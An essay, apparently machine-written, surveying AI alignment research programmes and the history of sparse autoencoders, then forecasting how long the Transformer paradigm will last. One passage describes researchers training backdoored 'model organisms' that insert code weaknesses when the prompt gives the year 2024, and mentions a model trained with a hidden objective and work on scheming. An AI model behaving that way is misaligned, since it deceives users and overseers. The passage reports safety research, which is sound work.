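Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, has never settled on one approach the way the rest of AI settled on deep learning. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes it as united by a shared goal rather than a shared methodology. Some alignment researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, while others train language models to misbehave and study the results. A success in one area may matter little in the other. Alignment may therefore never have had a dominant paradigm, only several concurrent research programmes.

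Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, tried to map these programmes without deciding in advance what they were. They collected alignment texts, used software to group similar ones, and found several subfields growing in parallel. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises their five groups:

- agent alignment, on systems that learn to act in an environment
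- foundations, on theory to guide the rest
- tool alignment, on systems that classify, predict or generate, including language models
- value alignment, on extracting human preferences
- AI governance, on social and political questions

The groups are not quite the same as research programmes. Tool alignment, for example, includes both interpretability and methods for supervising advanced systems, though the two rest on different ideas.

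Kirchner and colleagues found that the field grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. A programme that kept publishing 20 articles a year would have shrunk to 5% of the field by 2022, so it is safer to date programmes by what their researchers did and wrote than by their share of papers.

### Five programmes

The oldest organised programme is agent foundations, which looks for mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would reason. It was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. Its clearest founding text is the technical agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote there in 2014. They wanted to understand reliable reasoning before anyone built a machine so powerful that it had to reason reliably.

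One result from this work concerns two copies of a program that can read each other's code. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks hopelessly circular. Write C for "this program cooperates" and □C for "there is a proof of C". Because the copies are identical, the program's rule guarantees that

□C → C.

By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove □C → C can also prove C. Both copies therefore find the proof and cooperate.

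It is much less clear how such theorems apply to a large language model. An early contributor to the cooperation result, commenting on the alignment researcher Richard Ngo's post *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, wrote that agent foundations had little connection to the AI systems now in development and was "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Ngo replied to another sceptic that physics must also have looked too messy for simple laws before Newton. MIRI gave priority to policy and public communication from January 2024 because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Ngo and others still work on the theory and now hope to apply it to neural networks.

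A second programme tries to learn human values from what people do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic method, inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. In 2016 Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed a version in which the machine knows that it is uncertain about a person's goal and tries to help anyway. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and that people pick the drink they prefer 90% of the time. After the owner picks tea once, the probability of a preference for tea is

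(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The weak point is the 90% assumption. If the robot assumed instead that people usually pick the drink they like less, the same choice would suggest that the person prefers coffee. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2017 that one cannot tell from behaviour alone which assumption is right, even by favouring simpler explanations. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) adds that a machine that learns from observed behaviour will pick up human biases, and proposes aligning it with stated principles instead.

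Interest in this programme fell partly because RLHF took over its most practical part. A developer can improve a chatbot by learning which of two answers people prefer, without first working out a full theory of their values.

Scalable oversight, the third programme, aims to help people judge systems cleverer than themselves. Ngo recounts in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that three similar proposals were circulating by about 2018: debate, iterated amplification, and recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them evaluate the next system. In a debate over a thousand-page record, two systems argue until their disagreement comes down to one line, and the judge checks only that line.

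Ngo thinks the researchers' engineering work on RLHF soon had little to do with these proposals, and that the promised next step "never came". That seems closer to the truth about what companies use to train their products, but it is too harsh on the research, which has continued. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious difficulty with debate, which was that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long that neither side could find the flaw. Language models then became good enough to debate. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about a story they could not read were right 88% of the time after watching two models debate the answer, compared with 60% without any help. Anthropic still has a scalable oversight team in 2026.

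Interpretability in its current form dates from *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues. They argued that people can read a network's internal parts much as an engineer reads a circuit. In one image-recognition network, they traced how detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies combined into a detector for cars. Interest grew as language models got larger, because researchers wanted a way to check a model without trusting its answers.

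The youngest programme studies models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic argued for it in August 2023 and called such models "model organisms", after the mice and flies biologists use. Five months later they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

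In a 2025 paper quoted by the magazine Transformer, researchers criticise work on scheming AI by comparing it with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which scientists read too much into what the animals did. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously, and want stricter experiments because of it.

| Programme | Founding text | Age in late 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2014 | 12 years | Smaller, and no longer MIRI's priority |
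| Learning human values | 2000 or 2016 | 26 or 10 years | Partly absorbed into RLHF |
| Scalable oversight | 2018 | 8 years | Active again since models improved |
| Interpretability | 2020 | 6 years | Active, with more practical aims |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 2023 | 3 years | Active |

These ages can't test the claim that a dominant paradigm lasts two to ten years, because none of the programmes has clearly dominated the field or clearly ended. Most of the ages would fit the claim, however.

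### Ngo's three waves

Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, divides the history of AI safety and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that paid for much of the research, into three waves. In the first, from 2005 to 2013, people worked out their basic ideas, often on blogs. In the second, they founded organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team, and began trying to influence the world. The third began when they did so on a large scale, around the time of ChatGPT, open letters and international summits.

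He calls this history very stylised and its starting date a little arbitrary. It describes the movement's reach, so a new wave does not necessarily mean new research methods. Scalable oversight and interpretability, for example, both began in the second wave and continued into the third.

For the research itself, Ngo describes a different turning point, a "partial paradigm shift" from MIRI's theory to a more practical approach around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015. Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic" AI, built from known methods without any new insight into intelligence. Ngo thinks Christiano was right about how AI would develop but that the practical approach went wrong, because companies could present almost any work on improving models as alignment. Ngo is a participant and a severe critic, so his account is more useful for the order of events than as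 a neutral judgment of the two approaches.

### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder, a method for splitting a network's activity into readable parts, has the best-documented rise and fall within alignment. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which had held up interpretability, and the method was meant to solve this problem.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that a network can store more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern of activity across the units. Two units could hold three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. The concepts interfere with one another, but this does little harm if they rarely occur together.

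A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the directions. It turns the activity x of one layer into a much longer list of numbers f, called features, and then rebuilds x from them. Researchers train it to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and no feature can be negative. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises heavy use of features, so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two.

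The penalty also distorts the results. If only one feature is active, its direction has length one, and its true strength is *a*, then the total is smallest when *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.08 comes out as 0. Several later versions were attempts to reduce this distortion.

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published encouraging results on language models in September 2023, as did Anthropic in October. Anthropic split a layer of 512 units in a very small model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. By May 2024 it had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When its researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model generated text in which it identified itself as the bridge.

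OpenAI followed in June with 16 million features from GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models that summer. OpenAI also reported that when GPT-4 ran on activity reconstructed from its features instead of the original activity, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed much of the information GPT-4 used.

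Google DeepMind then tested whether the features helped with the practical task of spotting harmful requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Lewis Smith and colleagues compared detectors built from the features with a linear probe, a much simpler and older method that computes a single weighted sum of the network's activity. The probe was almost perfect. The detectors did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

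In March 2025, about eighteen months after the first results, the DeepMind team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. It planned to keep using the method as one of its tools, but speculated that the field had over-invested in it. A month earlier, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Some of them also worked on DeepMind's study, so the two findings are not fully independent.

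Other researchers thought these tests used sparse autoencoders for the wrong task. In 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues recommended the method for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones, because a probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to label.

An experiment at Anthropic gave this view some support. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. But those three teams could also search the training data, and the fourth had access to neither the data nor the model's internals, so the experiment doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

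In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. It proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, trying the simplest method first, and measuring progress on a concrete task. The publication Transformer reported this as a retreat from some of the company's work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a network part by part. Although sparse autoencoders had become a lower research priority, Google DeepMind still supported them, and released a larger set for its newer Gemma models the same month.

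As of late 2026, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are probably best seen as useful for exploring a model and generating hypotheses, which researchers then need to check by other means. They have not become the general method for interpreting neural networks that many people hoped for in 2024. In 2026 Ngo praised Anthropic's interpretability research, "especially in their pre-SAE period".

### Do alignment researchers build on one another's work?

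In February 2023 Soares, who then ran MIRI, argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a talented newcomer with a vision of how to solve the problem nearly always started a new direction. Christiano's work did not speed up Yudkowsky's, and later arrivals did not speed up either. Soares considered this normal and healthy for a young field, but thought it meant alignment would need many years, however many people joined.

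Soares's examples fit agent foundations and related programmes well, but fit others less well. RLHF was applied to simulated robots, then to summarisation, then to ChatGPT, with each step building on the last. Several organisations improved sparse autoencoders within a year of the first results. Soares might answer that this was incremental work, which he had excluded. But if he counts only people with a new vision, it is not surprising that they seldom join an old one.

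New directions can also be the better choice when nobody knows which will work. Suppose there are four possible directions, each needing 20 years of work by one researcher and each with an independent 30% chance of success. Four researchers working together on one direction will finish in 5 years, with a 30% chance of success. If they work separately, they will take 20 years, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Soares expected AI to become dangerous in much less than 20 years, so the lack of stacking worried him.

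According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's retrospective, he thinks the field's biggest mistake was failing to recognise that science advances through new concepts that link together. On this view, even researchers who do build on one another's work may be making engineering progress without gaining much understanding.

### Learning, fashion or changing AI systems

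Google DeepMind seems to have changed its plans for sparse autoencoders mostly because of what it learned. The team chose a practical task, found that a method that needed less compute did it better than the autoencoders, and published its reasons for the change.

The earlier surge looks more like fashion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. He is not a neutral critic, since he has promoted a rival way of studying networks. But Transformer also reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods, and quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on the subject's attractions: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Linear probes were already a standard method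 in 2023, but thorough comparisons with them took more than a year to appear, which suggests that enthusiasm grew faster than testing.

Changes in AI systems explain other cases better. Debate experiments needed models that could argue, and a model can't hide a goal convincingly until it is fairly capable. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that certain earlier concerns don't apply to large language models, and estimates that alignment is roughly 10% to 20% solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Many people disagree, as the article's title indicates. If he is wrong, or if the next AI systems are not language models, programmes that now look obsolete could become relevant again.

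Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could repeat the same debate experiment with models from 2019, 2022 and 2026. If debate helps only with the newer models, the years of low interest were due more to the limits of earlier models than to fashion. Funders could give randomly chosen newcomers grants for any alignment topic. If those newcomers chose interpretability much less often than others did, funding had been drawing researchers to it. Researchers could also write down, before they start a programme, which result would persuade them to stop. If most of them then leave before seeing that result, their reason is probably something other than the evidence.

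## How long the current paradigm may last

Large language models built on the Transformer still dominate AI, so their age only sets a minimum for how long their dominance will last. In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander used that age to forecast what comes next. He was answering people who say that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. They conclude that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm.

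Alexander's argument goes like this:

1. AGI will very likely still use neural networks, and probably deep learning. Sceptics mostly object to something narrower, the Transformer-based language model.
2. The Transformer dates from 2017 and modern deep learning from about 2010, so they are nine and sixteen years old.
3. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. An advance as big as the Transformer should therefore come in about nine years, and one as big as deep learning in about sixteen.
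4. These are middle estimates with a wide spread. There is a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within about five.
5. Even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving in three to five years. Many people who trust language models expect AGI on about the same schedule.

### Where the numbers come from

The formula behind Alexander's figures comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he started from the idea in astronomy that observers are probably somewhere ordinary, because few places are special. He applied this to time. If nothing is special about the present, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime of whatever one is observing.

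Let a be a thing's age and r the fraction of its lifetime that has passed. Its whole lifetime is a/r, so it has a/r − a years left. It will last at least t more years if

a/r − a ≥ t, which means r ≤ a/(a + t).

Since r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is

P = a/(a + t).

Setting P to 75%, 50% and 25% gives t = a/3, t = a and t = 3a:

| Approach | Age in years | 25% chance of ending within | 50% chance | 75% chance |
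|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, in 2026 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, in 2026, counted from 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Deep learning, in January 2019, counted from 2012 | 6.3 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 19 years |

Alexander's arithmetic is therefore right, but the range is very wide. Gott's preferred version, repeated in *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (2007), gives a 95% range for the remaining lifetime of 1/39 to 39 times the past lifetime. For the Transformer, that means between twelve weeks and 351 years.

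The last row of the table applies the rule at the time Hao suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. The rule would have given deep learning a 45% chance of surviving until late 2026, or 54% if deep learning began in 2010. Deep learning did survive, but a forecast so close to even odds would have looked about as good if it hadn't.

Gott tested his 95% range on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. *Space Longevity* reports a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided. This is a fair test of the rule on average, but it is less impressive for any single leader because the range is so wide. For someone with four years in office, the rule predicts only another five weeks to 156 years.

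### When age is a poor guide

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) concludes that Gott's rule is partly right but applies less widely than he thought. For example, if every paradigm lasted exactly ten years, a nine-year-old one would have one year left, but the rule would still give it an even chance of lasting at least nine more. The fraction of a paradigm's lifetime that has passed, r, is equally likely to take any value only before its age is known. After that, the likely values of r depend on how long paradigms usually last.

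The formula can still be correct for someone who has no idea of the usual lifetime. Such a person might treat lifetimes of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years as equally likely, which gives each lifetime T a weight of 1/T. The chance of catching a thing of lifetime T at one particular age is also proportional to 1/T, so the combined weight is 1/T². Adding up the weights for all lifetimes above a + t, and dividing by the total for all lifetimes above a, gives

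(1/(a + t)) / (1/a) = a/(a + t).

Gott's formula is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much longer the Transformer will dominate, because there is so little history to use instead. The only earlier dominant design for deep language models was the recurrent network, which lasted about four years and so provides no evidence about what happens to a design after nine.

The forecast depends more on which advances count as new paradigms than on the exact starting date. If deep learning began in 2012 instead of 2010, the period with a 25% chance of a new paradigm shortens only from 5.3 years to 4.7. But Alexander's list of landmarks also includes neural networks in the 1950s and long chains of reasoning in 2024. The same rule gives a 25% chance of another advance like neural networks within about 23 years, and of another like long chains of reasoning within eight months. All of these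 can be sensible forecasts, so anyone predicting when "a new paradigm" will arrive has to say how large an advance they mean.

The year 2026 is also probably not a random moment, because people write about the end of a paradigm when it is in the news, as deep learning was in 2019 and language models are now. That attention could come in the middle of a boom or shortly before a collapse, so the direction in which it biases the forecast is unclear.

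### More researchers, some of them machines

Gott's rule counts years, but a successor comes out of research, and the amount of research grows every year. The number of papers at the conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's study rose by about 30% a year. One could apply the rule to papers instead of years, so that the Transformer has an even chance of lasting until researchers have published as many papers again as they have since 2017. At 30% growth, that takes only two and a half years:

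| What the rule counts | 25% point for the Transformer | 50% point | 75% point | Chance in 2019 that deep learning would last until late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 45% |
| Papers | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years | 11% |

One objection to counting papers is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as discoveries get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. That would justify counting years instead. But he argues that AI has gained researchers unusually fast and that AI systems will soon add to them, so the next paradigm should come sooner than Lindy's Law predicts. He calls the law "a useful upper bound".

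Deep learning's record is weak evidence against this. Its survival was a quarter as likely under the estimate based on papers as under the one based on years. This is only one case, and the calculation assumes that the 30% growth rate also held before 2017, but it suggests that extra researchers have done more to extend deep learning than to replace it. Nine years is also not a strict upper bound, because the rule gives the Transformer a 25% chance of lasting more than another 27 years.

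AI systems that do research could shorten or extend the current paradigm's life. They could shorten it by speeding up the search for a successor. For example, if the search would take nine years at today's pace, with six years of work that AI could do five times as fast and three years of waiting for large training runs, automation would cut the total to 4.2 years.

But AI would also improve the existing approach. AI systems work best when they can get a quick, clear score, and a small change to a Transformer is much easier to score than an odd idea that needs years of development. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs and sped up a calculation inside Gemini, Google's language model. A rival twice as efficient as the Transformer loses its whole advantage if AI doubles the Transformer's efficiency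 before the rival is ready.

My guess would be worth little here, and so would anyone's: no paradigm has yet ended with AI systems doing much of the research.

### Inventing a successor and switching to it

Alexander's dates mostly mark inventions, but a paradigm ends when most of a community works on something else. For convolutional networks, that shift came 24 years after the invention. The Transformer spread much faster, but even specialists did not expect it to be used so widely. Sasha Rush, who was working on translation software when it came out, recalled in Chris Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022) that it was obviously useful for translation at once, but he didn't think he could have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning. The next comparable design may therefore already exist without being widely adopted.

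Alexander expects that second wait to be short. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. Moonshot's recent models give this some support. In October 2025 it tested a new design called Kimi Linear in a model with 48 billion parameters. By July 2026 it had released Kimi K3, which uses much the same design and has 2.8 trillion parameters. However, Kimi Linear suits the chips and training methods that developers already have. A successor that needed different hardware would take longer.

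He also thinks leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale, as they still do. If scaling stops working, he expects the companies to spend a few months trying existing proposals until one succeeds. This partly undercuts his own forecast, because the date of the next change would then depend on when scaling stalls, and the Transformer's age is little evidence of that. His estimate of a few months also assumes that a workable proposal already exists. When neural networks lost support around 1970, the method that revived them didn't catch on until 1986.

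### State space models and other challengers

The Transformer's main weakness is the computation and memory it needs for long texts, since attention compares every pair of tokens and stores a key and a value for each token. The leading alternatives replace this store, which grows with the text, with a memory of fixed size.

Linear attention does so by leaving out the exponential that ordinary attention applies to each match between a query q and a key kᵢ. The weighted sum of the values vᵢ can then be rearranged:

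Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Sq.

S is a grid of numbers that doesn't depend on the query. The model adds each new token to S and can then discard the token. If each key and each value has 128 numbers, S holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token, so it needs more memory than S once the text passes 64 tokens, and about 15,600 times as much at a million tokens.

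The price is that memories blur together. A grid of this size can keep at most 128 keys fully separate. Newer versions reduce the problem by correcting old entries as well as adding new ones:

new S = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

Here Sk is what the memory currently returns for the key k. If β is 1 and the key has length one, the memory will return exactly v the next time the model looks up that key. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kimi Linear uses a version of this update with a gate that also lets old information fade.

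State space models reach a similar result from a different direction. They borrow equations that engineers use for systems that change over time:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and yₜ = Chₜ.

The state h is the memory, x is the input and y is the output. A controls how fast the memory fades, B controls what enters it, and C controls what the model reads from it. If A were a single number, 0.9, a token from ten steps ago would keep about 35% of its original strength. Mamba, the best-known model of this type, adjusts these settings for each token, so it can retain a name and let a filler word fade.

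A model with only a fixed memory can't go back to look up an exact phrase, so most developers who use these methods build hybrids that keep some attention layers. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025) found in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* that mixing attention with Mamba can balance quality and efficiency well, especially for long texts. Ai2 compares two of its own 7-billion-parameter models in *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), and says that hybrids can match or beat Transformers on standard benchmarks.

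The fixed memory may have benefits beyond speed. Li and Merrill (2026) explain in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that Transformers have theoretical limits on tracking a changing situation, such as which cup hides a ball after a series of swaps, and that recurrent layers ease those limits. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers in hybrids determine what information to look up, and the ordinary attention layers retrieve it.

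### What leading models use in 2026

Hybrids have moved from small experiments into some of the largest open models:

| Model | Fixed-memory layers | Attention layers that look up individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba (2024) | About 7 in 8 | About 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3.5, 397-billion-parameter version (2026) | 45 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 of 93 | 24 of 93 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 of 93 | 24 of 93, each limited to 2,048 tokens at a time |

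The Kimi figures come from Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, which calls K3 by far the biggest open model at its release and lists Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash as another hybrid. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) claimed that their hybrid was the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. They work for Moonshot, which sells the models, but the company's decision to build its largest model as a hybrid suggests that it believed the result.

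But the field has not settled on hybrids. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 model releases from 14 families, along with 11 of the best open models as of September 2026. They found that hybrids were becoming more common, but that designs overall were becoming more varied rather than converging on one. Some developers keep attention in every layer and reduce the computation it needs by having each token attend to only part of the text. Direct lookup of earlier tokens remained important among the best open models. It is not publicly known how far the leading closed models have changed.

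### The Frankle and Rush wager

In 2022, researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" would still hold "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush that it wouldn't. As of late November 2026, the bet is still open.

Rush took his side because he was impressed by S4, an early state space model, and wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. As early as October 2022, he told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." He reasoned that companies avoid big changes because they have to plan very large models years ahead, and that chips designed for Transformers would make other architectures harder to explore. He described the bet as being about the sociology of science as much as language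 processing.

Forecasters disagree about the result more than one would expect so close to the deadline. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) had Frankle's side at 98% in October 2025, up from 90% that February. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, had it at only 64% in April 2026. Both have few participants, and the Metaculus figure predates Kimi K3.

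Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since "Transformer-like" has no agreed meaning. According to one Manifold user, Rush counts mixture-of-experts models as Transformers if the experts are Transformers. Another user asked about hybrids, and a fellow trader answered, but neither bettor did. Frankle has almost certainly won if hybrids count. He has probably won even if they don't, but proving that would require details that the developers of closed models haven't disclosed.

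### Whether a hybrid is a new paradigm

Whether Kimi K3 is a Transformer depends on the definition. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a Transformer if it combines information between tokens mainly through attention, including linear attention. K3 qualifies because all 93 of its layers use attention of one kind or the other. Jamba does not, because most of its layers are Mamba layers. If only ordinary attention counted, neither would be a Transformer. Linear attention is also hard to separate from state space models such as Mamba, whose inventors showed in 2024 that some forms of the two perform the same calculation.

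A paradigm, as defined earlier, determines which problems researchers work on and what counts as a solution. By that definition, hybrids change the technique but not the paradigm. Their developers still train them on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, then apply reinforcement learning, and compare the results on the same benchmarks used for Transformers.

The gains also look too small for the kind of advance Alexander has in mind. Moonshot said K3's new design, together with better training and data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its predecessor. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was at least 7.9-fold in tests by Gundlach and colleagues. If hybrids take over completely, it would be fair to say that the pure Transformer was the dominant network design for about ten years, though the large language model's lifetime would continue.

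### Those who expect a deeper change

Yann LeCun, who led the early work on convolutional networks, thinks AGI could come from deep learning but not from language models. As *The Post-Transformer Era* reports, he argues that a system that has to produce one token after another can't plan. He has also put the argument in terms of errors. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

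(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that an answer is still correct is 37% after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500. The formula holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake, which was closer to the truth in 2023 than it is now. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and correct their own errors along the way. LeCun's objection also applies to hybrids, because they too write one token at a time. It does not apply to text diffusion models, which revise a whole passage at once, though many of them use a Transformer to do it. LeCun favours systems that learn to predict, in abstract form, what will happen next in the world.

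Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a more radical break. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers add to them. His main evidence that something better exists is the human cortex, which can learn to found a company or invent a science without first copying billions of pages of text. In 2025 he guessed that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years" and might need no more than one gaming graphics card to train. Gott's rule gives a probability of only 37% that deep learning will end between 5 and 25 years from now.

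If Byrnes is right, measures of adoption would give almost no warning. He expects the new approach to look irrelevant until perhaps two years or less before it surpasses people, so it might never attract enough papers to meet Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning criteria. The cortex shows that such a learning method is possible, but not when researchers might discover it, and neuroscientists have been looking for a long time. However, experiments on the scale of a human brain have only just become cheap. One 2025 estimate put the cost of a training run with about as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime at around $200,000, falling to about $30,000 five years later.

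Byrnes's most specific objection is that a system trained by imitation can't become a continual learner, one that keeps acquiring new skills from experience after its release. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, some readers replied that developers already train language models by trial and error as well as by imitation. They saw the lack of continual learning as a commercial choice, since companies replace their models every few months anyway. A language model that learned an unfamiliar job over several months, without its developer retraining it, would be strong evidence against Byrnes's claim.

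Other people expect the present approach to be enough. Dubach quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying in March 2026, "We don't see a wall." Alexander thinks the best forecast is that the current trend will continue, even if language models eventually fail, because a successor would probably start where they stopped. OpenAI's Sam Altman, however, expects someone to find a new architecture that is "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", even though his company has bet heavily on Transformers.
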